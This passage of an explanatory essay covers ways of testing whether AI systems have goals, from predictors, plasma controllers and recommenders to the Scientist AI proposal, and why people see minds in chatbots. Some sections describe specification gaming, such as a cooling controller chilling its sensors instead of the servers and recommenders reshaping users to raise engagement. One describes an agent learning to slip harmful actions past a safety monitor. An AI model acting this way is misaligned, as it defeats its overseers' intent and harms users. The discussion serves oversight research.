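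Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the measure by Everitt and colleagues, which compares a system's performance with its full capability, might work better in such cases. But for the stone, actual performance, random performance and performance at full capability are all equal, so the formula divides zero by zero.

### How finely can an observer specify a goal?

The objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it is very hard in general to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition added.

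MEG can sometimes do this if the tests vary the extra condition. Suppose a mouse stands where four corridors meet. One leads to cheddar, one to brie and two to nothing, and the positions change between trials. The table gives the scores in nats for two possible goals.

| Mouse's behaviour | Score for "get cheddar" | Score for "get any cheese" |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheddar | 1.39 | 0.69 |
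| Takes cheddar and brie equally often | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Always takes the cheddar, in trials with no brie | 1.39 | 1.39 |

In the last row, the two goals predict the same choices, so more trials of that kind would not distinguish them, but adding brie would. An observer can therefore use behaviour to investigate any condition that the tests can vary, but not one that never varies.

Even then, the highest-scoring goal is not always the right one, as CliffWorld showed. The mouse in the top row might want any cheese and notice the cheddar first. Taking away the cheddar would help distinguish the two goals, because a mouse that wanted only cheddar would have no reason to prefer the brie to an empty corridor.

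Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, asked how anyone could attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and chilled white Burgundy to a creature that could not ask for it. He also thought that language can make a desire seem more precise than it is. He imagined a customer who orders baked beans and is startled when the waiter asks how many. Similarly, an observer who describes a controller's goal as "keep the plasma 5 centimetres from the wall" may be describing it more precisely than its behaviour supports.

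### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard next put two mice in the grid. Each smells the cheese and reacts to the other's move, but they move at the same time, so the causal graph contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists can look for an equilibrium, in which each mouse's policy is the best response to the other's, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

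The problem is easier when policies are frozen. If the mice take turns and the second mouse no longer learns, the observer can treat the second mouse as part of the environment, like the wind in CliffWorld. A chess network's score against a fixed opponent is also well defined, although it may not hold against other opponents. If both systems keep learning from each other, neither has a fixed environment, and the objection still applies.

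### The same problem inside the network

The question of granularity still arises when researchers search inside a network. A probe learns from labelled examples, so someone must first decide which examples count as the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow and has no representation of cheese. Similarly, the channels that track cheese in the maze solver might also track a yellow ball, and researchers would have to put one in the maze to find out.

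Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement a goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

This is weak evidence against the work on Sokoban and the maze solver. The small networks sorted data points and had no outcome to pursue. The classifiers also compared raw weights across separately trained networks, whereas Bush, Mini and their colleagues read activations within a single network and edited them to see whether its behaviour changed. Separately trained networks also do not always differ so much, since those trained on Sokoban had similar circuits.

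### What a reference frame fixes

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that an observer can test for agency only after making choices that the system does not determine. They start from a common definition, on which a system has agency if it is separate from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires such a choice. Together, these choices form a reference frame.

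The observer has to draw a boundary around the system. If a person feels their way with a stick, the observer may or may not count the stick as part of the agent. With a neural network, the observer can count all the layers as the agent, or count only the last few and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment. The observer can also include the training process that created the policy.

The observer must then decide what counts as the system's own action. A bird acts when it flaps its wings, but a wall does not act when a wrecking ball knocks it down. In a causal graph, the answer depends on which variables the graph contains and how the observer labels them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton's algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example if the graph's mechanism variables are labelled, but finds none if the same graph omits the labels. MEG is the same with or without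 the labels, but it depends on other choices, such as how finely the observer records the actions, because the maximum score grows with the number of distinct actions.

Whether a system counts as goal-directed also depends on which goals the observer considers. Abel and colleagues note that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and that a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though that interpretation may be trivial.

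The form in which an observer writes goals also matters. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, discuss a proof that some ways of dividing policies into good and bad cannot be expressed by any reward function that scores each step separately. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each, and its goal is to turn the same way twice. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. Then

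(L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂) = (L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂)

The two good routes have the same combined reward as the two bad routes, so the good routes cannot both beat both bad ones. If the robot picks its first turn at random and then always repeats it, its MEG is zero for every reward of this kind. If the observer instead allows a utility function over the whole route, the robot's MEG for turning the same way twice is 0.69.

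Finally, the observer has to say what counts as adaptation. A frozen coil controller is adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule behind its commands has to change.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of their claim that agency depends on a reference frame, and that they do not know which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. An object's speed also depends on a reference frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Nobody has such rules for agency, so two reviewers who use different frames may have no way to compare their scores.

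### What the observer can still get wrong

Once an observer has chosen a frame, however, they don't get to choose the result. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a thermostat in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The observer picks a "good set" of states, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees, and treats staying within it as the thermostat's goal. The thermostat counts as a good regulator if there is some collection of states, all within the good set, that it and the room never leave once they are in it. Another observer could pick 10 to 12 degrees, but a thermostat set to 21 would fail that test in an ordinary heated room. Virgo and colleagues say the goal belongs to the observer as much as to the system, but the patterns that make an interpretation possible are a real property of the system.

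Rajcic and Søgaard think anyone who follows Dennett gives up on objective measurement, because several interpretations can be equally valid. But Dennett called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" that an observer can detect only by using the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, and argues that they would still miss real patterns in human behaviour if they never thought of people as having beliefs and goals.

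McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, replies that nobody has found a test that separates real patterns from spurious ones. One can divide any data set into a pattern and leftover noise in infinitely many ways, and he concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. His example of sea level makes this conclusion less alarming for an overseer. Oceanographers find a bulge at the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation, and much smaller local variations, which they attribute to tides, winds and other causes. Both patterns are in the same measurements, and they are compatible. In the same way, "get any cheese" may be a rough description of a mouse and "get cheddar" a closer one. An overseer needs to know which description predicts what the mouse will do in the cases that matter, and can leave open which is more real.

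Interventions can narrow the choice further. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes using them to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Edits to trained networks already come close to this, suggesting that the maze solver stores a destination and that the Sokoban network repairs its plan when someone disturbs it. A rock has nothing comparable to edit. Researchers still had to choose what to call a goal, but the networks' responses to the edits did not depend on that choice.

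Behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal completely, but Arghal and colleagues list demanding conditions for this. The observer must see the whole state and be able to design new environments, and the system must maximise its utility perfectly, even in environments it has never encountered. An engineer with a good simulator may meet the conditions on the observer, but trained networks often fail to maximise utility perfectly, as the forgotten chess puzzles show.

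### What to write down before reporting a score

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures may be useful in practice, but ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only where they are appropriate. A reviewer should do both before seeing the results. Since every system fits some goal, a reviewer who chooses the frame afterwards could justify almost any verdict. For the EAST fusion controller, the record might look like this.

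| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary of the system | The frozen policy, without its training process or the engineers who set its targets |
| Actions | The controller's commands at every step |
| Outcomes measured | Plasma shape, height and current, and the time of the transition to the diverted state |
| Goals compared | The smoothest transition and the earliest bonus, each as a utility function over the whole run |
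| Baseline | Commands chosen at random |
| Conditions | The simulator, its settings and the range of target currents |
| What counts as adaptation | A change in the rule that produces commands, not just in the commands |
| What would count against each goal | Choosing the other goal's commands when the two conflict |

The reviewer should then change the entries that seem most open to dispute and recalculate the scores. If the earliest bonus predicts the commands better under every reasonable choice of outcomes and baseline, the conclusion does not depend on one reviewer's preferences. If the ranking reverses when the reviewer measures smoothness differently, the report should give both results and the definition of smoothness used for each.

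## How do the tests come out for predictors, controllers and recommenders?

Hurricane models, plasma controllers and news recommenders differ in what their outputs can change and in whether training rewarded them for changing it. Both differences affect which variables an overseer should measure and which experiments are worth running.

| | Hurricane model | Plasma controller | News recommender |
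|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Forecast of a storm's path and strength | Commands to the coils | Choice of article |
| What the output can change | Evacuations, but not the storm | The plasma | Clicks now, interests later |
| Feasible experiment | Compare forecasts for crowded and empty coasts | Disturb one variable at a time in a simulator | Retrain in a simulator where articles can't change users |
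| Likely verdict | No goal | A goal, but an uncertain one outside tested conditions | Depends on whether training or selection rewarded later clicks |

These experiments and verdicts are inferences from how such systems work and from studies of simpler or related ones. They are not published findings.

### Forecasting hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's weather model to some of the blended forecasts it consults (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States that October, conventional models at first predicted that it would head for south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Meteorologists told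 Meszaros that they do not know why the model gets a forecast right or wrong.

A storm-forecasting model can't change a storm's path, so its MEG is zero for any utility function over that path. But its forecasts can influence who evacuates, so its MEG could be well above zero for a utility function over evacuation. Accurate forecasts help people evacuate, so assuming the model has that goal would predict its forecasts better than chance. However, an accurate model with no goal would produce the same forecasts.

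The two explanations imply different forecasts where exaggeration would make more people leave. A model with the goal of moving people to safety would overstate the danger more for a crowded coast than for an empty one. Researchers could look for this in archived forecasts by comparing storms that formed in similar weather. They would have to check the direction of the errors as well as their size, because having more instruments near cities might be enough to make forecasts there more accurate.

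The causal test is easier to settle by reasoning about how a model was trained. GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model, learned from records of the atmosphere between 1979 and 2017. Training would have produced the same model even if the public had reacted differently to its forecasts, because neither the data nor the training objective depended on that reaction. The answer could change if developers began selecting versions of a model by how many people each one persuaded to evacuate.

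In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) examined GraphCast's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few recognisable features. At each of 40,962 points on the globe, it replaced 512 activations with 32 active features from a set of 4,096. One feature followed tropical cyclones, scoring 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding the storms and avoiding false alarms. The best single activation scored 0.01.

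MacMillan and Ouellette then multiplied this feature by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida (2021). Higher factors strengthened the storm and lower ones weakened it, while its path stayed roughly the same. The largest increase made the storm grow beyond what is physically plausible. The edit shows that GraphCast uses an internal representation of the storm, but such a representation is closer to a belief than to a goal. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model favours one kind of storm over another.

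The same caution applies to signs of look-ahead. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, studied 205 cyclones in GraphCast, which forecasts the weather six hours ahead. The feature that best tracked a cyclone's position matched the storm's current location in early layers, but in deeper layers the corresponding feature better matched its location six hours later. That future location is just the answer GraphCast is computing. GraphCast has no move to choose, whereas in Leela's network information about future moves affected the choice of a present move.

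### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Drivers, investors and voters, unlike storms, react to forecasts. A prediction that influences the outcome it is about is called performative. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this influence made economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts later scholars' reply that an accurate forecast exists in principle if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome.

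Let f(p) be the probability of an event after a forecaster announces that its probability is p. The announcement is accurate if

f(p) = p

Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear that a traffic jam is likely, so that announcing a probability p makes the true probability of a jam f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecaster announces 80 per cent, enough drivers stay away that the true probability falls to 32 per cent. An announcement of 50 per cent is accurate, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

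Some situations have more than one accurate forecast. If a forecaster gives a bank a 5 per cent chance of failing, depositors may stay calm and leave the chance at 5 per cent. If the forecaster says 90 per cent, depositors may rush to withdraw and make that forecast accurate too. Training for accuracy does not determine which forecast a predictor should give. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that one can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

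A predictor can do harm in this way without having a goal. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, cite a case in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia. Their risk was lower because doctors treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the prediction to treat them less would have endangered them.

Researchers could measure a forecast's influence by showing it to one randomly chosen group and withholding it from another. That would show what the predictor can change, but an overseer would still need to know whether training rewarded the change. A predictor that learns from a fixed record of the past gets no reward for making its own forecasts come true. But if training scores each new forecast against events that the forecast influenced, and those scores shape later forecasts, making people more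 predictable becomes one way for the predictor to improve its scores.

### Which variable does a controller hold steady?

Modern plasma controllers follow a 2022 paper by Jonas Degrave and colleagues, *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. Subbotin and colleagues note that it introduced a learned controller that turns raw magnetic measurements directly into commands. Besides the work on DIII-D and EAST, Adishchev and colleagues list successors for the HL-3 and EXL-50U machines.

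Such a system is trained to stay near a target, so finding a goal in it should surprise nobody. A high MEG score for the target shape under ordinary conditions would only confirm that training had worked. A frozen controller would also fail the causal test, for the same reason as a thermostat, whatever it was steering towards. It is more useful to find out which variable the controller still holds steady when variables that moved together in training no longer do.

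Engineers could find out by disturbing the simulated plasma and calculating, for each variable,

share cancelled = 1 − (movement with the controller ÷ movement with fixed commands)

Suppose a disturbance would push the plasma's outer edge 4 centimetres off target if the commands stayed fixed, but only 1 centimetre with the controller running. The controller has cancelled 75 per cent of the disturbance's effect on the edge. If the same disturbance would move the centre 2 centimetres under fixed commands but only 0.1 with the controller, the controller has cancelled 95 per cent of the effect there. The comparison has to be brief because plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds, and the plasma would soon be lost under fixed commands.

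Repeating the calculation under increasingly unusual conditions would show which variables the controller stops regulating first. In the DIII-D run with extra heating, the centre stayed on target while the outer edge drifted, which suggests that control of the edge may fail first. One run can't establish that, or show whether the controller was unable to hold the edge or had learned to favour the centre.

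The controller also receives only magnetic measurements, not the plasma's shape itself. As long as the sensors are accurate, holding the measurements steady and holding the plasma steady require the same commands. To tell the two apart, engineers could shift one sensor's reading by the amount that a 2-centimetre movement would produce. A controller that relies on that sensor alone would move the plasma about 2 centimetres to correct a nonexistent error, while one that compares many sensors would move it less.

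As with the maze solver, one could attribute the first controller's error to a wrong goal or a false belief. For a frozen policy without memory, both explanations may predict exactly the same commands, and the engineers would need to fix the problem either way. A probe could still help by showing whether the activations follow the plasma's true position or the position the faulty sensor implies.

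A cooling controller in a data centre could present a simpler version of this problem. Suppose engineers reward it for saving electricity as long as the temperature sensors stay below 27 degrees. It might learn to keep the servers cool, or to direct cold air at the sensors. To find out which, the engineers could place extra thermometers among the servers, unconnected to the controller, and then move the original sensors. If the cold air followed the sensors and the servers warmed up, the controller had been regulating the temperature of the sensors instead of the servers.

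### What a recommender gains by changing its users

A recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its users or, as in Kenton and colleagues' example, by making those users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues investigated when training leads a system to change its users. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the score, and "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough training. An incentive can be present but hidden, for example because training is based only on immediate results.

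In two small tests, a learner can improve its later score only by sacrificing some of its present score. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step.

The second test is a game in which the learner plays against its own previous choice. The table gives its reward at each step.

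| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating earns half a point less than defecting now but adds a full point at the next step. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the training algorithm to consider only the immediate reward, so the learner was supposed to defect.

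With ordinary training, the learners behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward was unchanged, but with large populations the learners often began to sacrifice immediate score for later gains. The selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier sacrifices.

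Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimated value for each action, failed the second test in three of five runs even without selection between learners. In those runs the learner cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to be followed by good rewards, which raise the learner's estimate of the value of cooperating.

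Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service. They assumed that showing users an article increases their interest in similar ones, and that users return more often if they like what they see. They ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 learners and selecting for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At the same level of accuracy, users changed more with selection than without it if accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less if it was below.

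This is weaker evidence than the two small tests provide, because the recommenders did not visibly give up clicks to change their users. The simulation also guaranteed that users would change. One remedy rotates learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from the changes it has made. In the small tests, it cut the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training in most cases, but it did not work well in the news simulation. Some of the extra change there may therefore have come simply from accurate recommenders spreading faster through the population.

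A more decisive experiment would test whether a recommender sacrifices immediate clicks for influence over users. Engineers could have it choose between the article a simulated user is most likely to click and a less appealing one that would make the user more predictable next month. If it chose the second, they would retrain it in a version of the simulator where articles have no effect on users' interests. If the preference disappeared, the recommender had favored the second article because of its influence on users. Engineers could also look for activations that encode a forecast of how a user's interests will change, overwrite the forecast, and see whether the recommendation changes. These experiments require a realistic simulator of users, which is much harder to build than a simulator of a plasma.

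Until someone runs such an experiment on a commercial system, the best evidence is how the company trains and selects its recommenders. A system rewarded for months of engagement has plenty of opportunity to learn that changing users increases engagement, while one trained on fixed records to predict the next click has little. A company could also accidentally create an incentive to change users if it repeatedly tried several versions on them for a few weeks and kept the one with the most clicks. That would work much like population-based training, even if each version had learned only to predict the next click.

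### Where is the goal in a combined system?

A few lines of code can turn a predictor into a controller. Suppose a network predicts the temperature and electricity use for any cooling setting in a data centre. A search program runs the network on 1,000 settings and, from those predicted to keep the servers cool enough, applies the one with the lowest predicted electricity use.

An engineer can locate the goal by changing one part at a time. If the engineer changes the search program to pick the highest predicted electricity use instead of the lowest, the same predictor helps to waste electricity. If the engineer changes only the predictor, swapping in a different but equally accurate one, the two programs still save electricity. The goal is therefore in the search program, although that program cannot pursue it without a predictor.

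The pair can also steer towards something nobody specified. The search picks the setting with the best forecast, and with 1,000 to choose from, that forecast will often be too optimistic. The predictor might be accurate for almost every setting and still regularly mislead the search. Engineers who tested only the predictor's average accuracy would miss this.

The hurricane model is also part of a combined system. It can generate 1,000 scenarios for a storm, but human specialists decide how much weight to give the model. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can change their forecasts wildly from one run to the next, and that an algorithm does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. The specialists and the institution that employs them, rather than the model, have the goal of protecting the public.

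Machines make more of the choices in automated laboratories. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe AI systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments, run them in an automated laboratory, and use the results to start the next round. One such system, Albert, has a part called the Theorist that proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, and another called the Director that picks the most useful one, according to *An AI Scientist benchmark* (2026) by ARIA, a British research funding agency.

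Either the Director or the Theorist could steer the research toward a goal. Changing the Director's criterion for usefulness would change which experiments the laboratory runs, but the Director can pick only from what the Theorist proposes. A Theorist that never proposed a certain kind of hypothesis would steer the research as effectively as a Director that always rejected it. An overseer would need to test each part with the other held fixed, and then test the two together.

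### Can a powerful predictor stay free of goals?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to make AI safer by separating prediction from choice. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals. It would work with statements in natural or formal language, but much of the argument applies to any predictor, including those that produce no language.

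The Scientist AI proposal is based on the argument that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the ways a system can act on the world. Removing any one of the three should prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and be able to act only by reporting probabilities. It would learn from a fixed set of data, answer each query without remembering earlier ones, and aim for the single correct probability given its data and initial assumptions. GraphCast already meets the fixed-data condition.

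*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the training requirement that developers must never reward or select a predictor for what happens after they deploy it. This rules out reinforcement learning, and also choosing between saved versions of the network by comparing errors measured after deployment. That kind of selection changed the learners' behaviour in Krueger's tests.

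The 2026 paper then proves a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Among untrained predictors with the same score on the training objective, some share is dangerous, and R is the largest that share gets at any score. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

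Those figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing a major disaster would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. Both arguments are plausible, but the bound offers little reassurance without them. It also covers only harm from hidden goals in the predictor itself, not harm from ordinary mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build around it.

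The last exclusion matters because such agents are easy to build. The 2025 paper points out that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carry out the answers. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that an honest answer to a question about curing cancer might include building an agent to do it. Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor also estimate the harm an answer could cause and withhold the answer if the estimate is too high, a safeguard that depends on the estimate being accurate.

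The same post argues that a system can't learn what causes what by observation alone, so a scientist that never acts will fall behind one that experiments. A commenter replied that reasonable assumptions help, such as the assumption that causes usually come before their effects. A predictor can also learn from experiments that others have run, but someone or something must choose those experiments. In an automated laboratory, a part like Albert's Director may choose them.

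Performative prediction poses a different difficulty. The 2025 paper suggests asking the predictor what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world, which removes any benefit from manipulative answers. However, a traffic forecast made on that assumption will be wrong once drivers react to it. The 2026 paper lets the predictor account for the effects of publishing its answer, while training still ignores them. If several answers would each prove accurate, separate code chooses between them by written criteria that an auditor can read, although the choice still influences the world.

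The hardest objection to answer may be commercial. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that economic pressure to reduce human supervision will favour autonomous systems, even if AI can reach superhuman performance without being agentic. Bengio accepted in an interview with Robert Wiblin that companies are building agents and customers want them. He suggests using non-agentic predictors to improve the monitors that companies already place around agents. The predictor would then again be part of a combined system, with the agent doing the searching. An agent trained to get its proposals approved might learn to find harmful actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, so an overseer would have to test the two together.

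## Do people see goals more readily in systems that talk?

Most tests for goals need a simulator, access to the network or a second round of training, so nobody runs them on every system. An overseer usually has to suspect a goal before looking for one. If people suspect goals mainly in systems that talk, they may test chatbots and overlook controllers. There is evidence that talking makes a system seem more like a mind, but the evidence that people overlook goals in silent systems is much weaker.

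### ELIZA

ELIZA, the first chatbot, had no aim for its users. Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program searched a typed sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them, and put the pieces into a stock reply. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", it could keep the word "hate" from between "you" and "me" and ask what made the user think it hated them. If it found no keyword, it could make a general remark or reuse something from earlier in the conversation.

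Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist "had some purpose" in asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. He later wrote that brief exposure to the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". These are anecdotes, and the secretary may have wanted privacy only because she was typing something personal. ELIZA also worked best when users were told to treat it as a psychiatrist, so they had a reason to expect a purpose before they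 read any replies.

### What makes a chatbot seem to have a mind?

Until recently, only people could produce fluent, responsive language. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people therefore assume, as a rule of thumb, that such language comes from a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, argue that people now attribute intentions to a system because of what it says rather than how it looks, but they do not propose a way to test this.

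Surveys give the idea some support. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. People who used it more often attributed more, but perhaps seeing a mind in ChatGPT leads people to use it more. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gives better evidence of cause. After participants read ChatGPT's replies to three short prompts, they gave it higher ratings for agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). However, language may not be the reason, since watching a chess program win three games might raise its ratings too.

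What people hear about a chatbot also affects how they judge it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models, although the models were the same in every condition.

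How much of a mind people attribute to a chatbot may depend more on their own personality than on the chatbot's style. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) simulated the users as well as the assistant, because real people can't be assigned personalities. Nine of 13 user characteristics, including a need for relationships, made simulated users attribute more of a mind to the assistant. The assistant's conversational style made no difference. But simulated users may only reproduce what people have written about chatbots, so the result needs confirmation with real users.

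One survey is evidence against a large effect of language on public opinion. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 18.8 per cent of American respondents in 2023 thought some existing AI was sentient, while 42.2 per cent did not and 39.0 per cent were unsure. The answers had not changed significantly since 2021, although ChatGPT had come out in between. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents gave a mean answer of 4.04 to whether the average AI has intentions.

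*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) examined 15 years of research papers and found the most human-like wording in those about language models. It measured how well "he" or "she" would fit in place of a system's name, compared with "it". *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) used a simpler version of the measure and found such wording in just over 40 per cent of abstracts on language models in January 2023 and 48 per cent by December 2024. Grammar may explain part of the human-like wording, because someone describing a chatbot's answer needs a verb such as "says" or "replies", whether or not they think the chatbot has a mind.

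### Claude and AlphaFold

The biologist Richard Dawkins talked to Claude for three days and could not persuade himself that it was not conscious. In a reply for The Nerve, the neuroscientist Anil Seth wrote that people are more likely to attribute consciousness to chatbots like Claude than to AlphaFold. He thinks this probably reflects human psychology rather than the systems themselves, since both are algorithms that run on silicon and learned from vast amounts of data.

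Seth's comparison of Claude and AlphaFold is an observation, not an experiment, and it concerns consciousness rather than goals. The two systems are a poor match for studying goals, because Claude can influence its user but AlphaFold can't influence the protein whose structure it predicts. Someone who suspects a goal only in Claude may therefore be responding to that difference rather than to Claude's use of language. A chatbot and a chess program would be a fairer pair, because a chess program can also influence its opponent.

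Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that people tend to assume a machine with language is also conscious, because they regard language as distinctively human and know that they themselves are conscious. This explanation works less well for goals, since few people think of goals as distinctively human, and most would say that a mouse wants cheese.

### Triangles with aims

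People can see goals in moving pieces of cardboard. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a silent film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a door. They showed it to 34 women students and asked them only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining student used almost entirely geometrical terms, but called the large triangle "he" at one point.

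The other 33 all wrote that the triangles fought and that the large one, shut in the rectangle, tried to get out. Heider and Simmel then told a new group of 36 to interpret the shapes as people, and 33 of them said that the disc went into the rectangle to escape the fight or for a similar reason. The film had no words, so this agreement must have come largely from how the shapes moved. When a third group watched the film in reverse, nearly everyone still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

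The experiment shows that people can easily use the language of goals for things that don't speak, but a person can describe a triangle as trying to escape without believing that it has a goal. The students were telling the story of a film, and its makers had planned the fight. To learn whether people believe that a thing has a goal, researchers would have to ask them to predict what it will do next.

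### Robots and game players

People also attribute minds to machines that move. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) cites a study in which most participants attributed at least some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner, as well as to the language model GPT-3 and a voice assistant. Other studies have found that people often explain a robot's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, especially if it looks human, makes gestures or moves its eyes.

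Ladak and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They showed 975 Americans 13 entities each, drawn from a list of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant and an adult human. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity, then rated how far it could "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it could exercise self-control. The average of the two ratings was the entity's agency score. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rock scored 4 and the adult human 94.

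The AI systems scored between 22 and 39. Cicero, which negotiates in words while playing the board game Diplomacy, scored highest, followed by AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi without using language. Participants rated six systems above ChatGPT, three that talk (Cicero, the humanoid robot Sophia and the task-performing program AgentGPT) and three that do not (AlphaZero, a self-driving Tesla and the four-legged robot Spot). The differences between ChatGPT and the top systems were small, less than half a standard deviation. But if talking were the main reason people see goals, AlphaZero and the Tesla should have scored below ChatGPT.

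The descriptions may have influenced these scores. Participants read that AlphaZero uses "advanced gaming strategies", whereas ChatGPT's description mentions only conversation, answers and information. They did not talk to ChatGPT or watch AlphaZero play, and some of the systems were unfamiliar to them. Cicero and AlphaZero are the study's most closely matched pair, but they play different games, and Cicero's description mentions deception.

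The ranking changed when participants rated how wrong it would be for each system to harm someone and how much blame it would deserve for a bad outcome. The Tesla came first, but the companion chatbot Replika and the mental health chatbot Wysa now scored above AlphaZero. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may have been thinking of the harm each system could do. The robot puppy Jennie scored highest of the AI systems on the capacity for pleasure and pain, although it had the lowest agency score. ChatGPT did not differ significantly from a rock on that capacity, so evidence about which systems seem conscious is a poor guide to which seem to have goals.

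### The same words from a person and a machine

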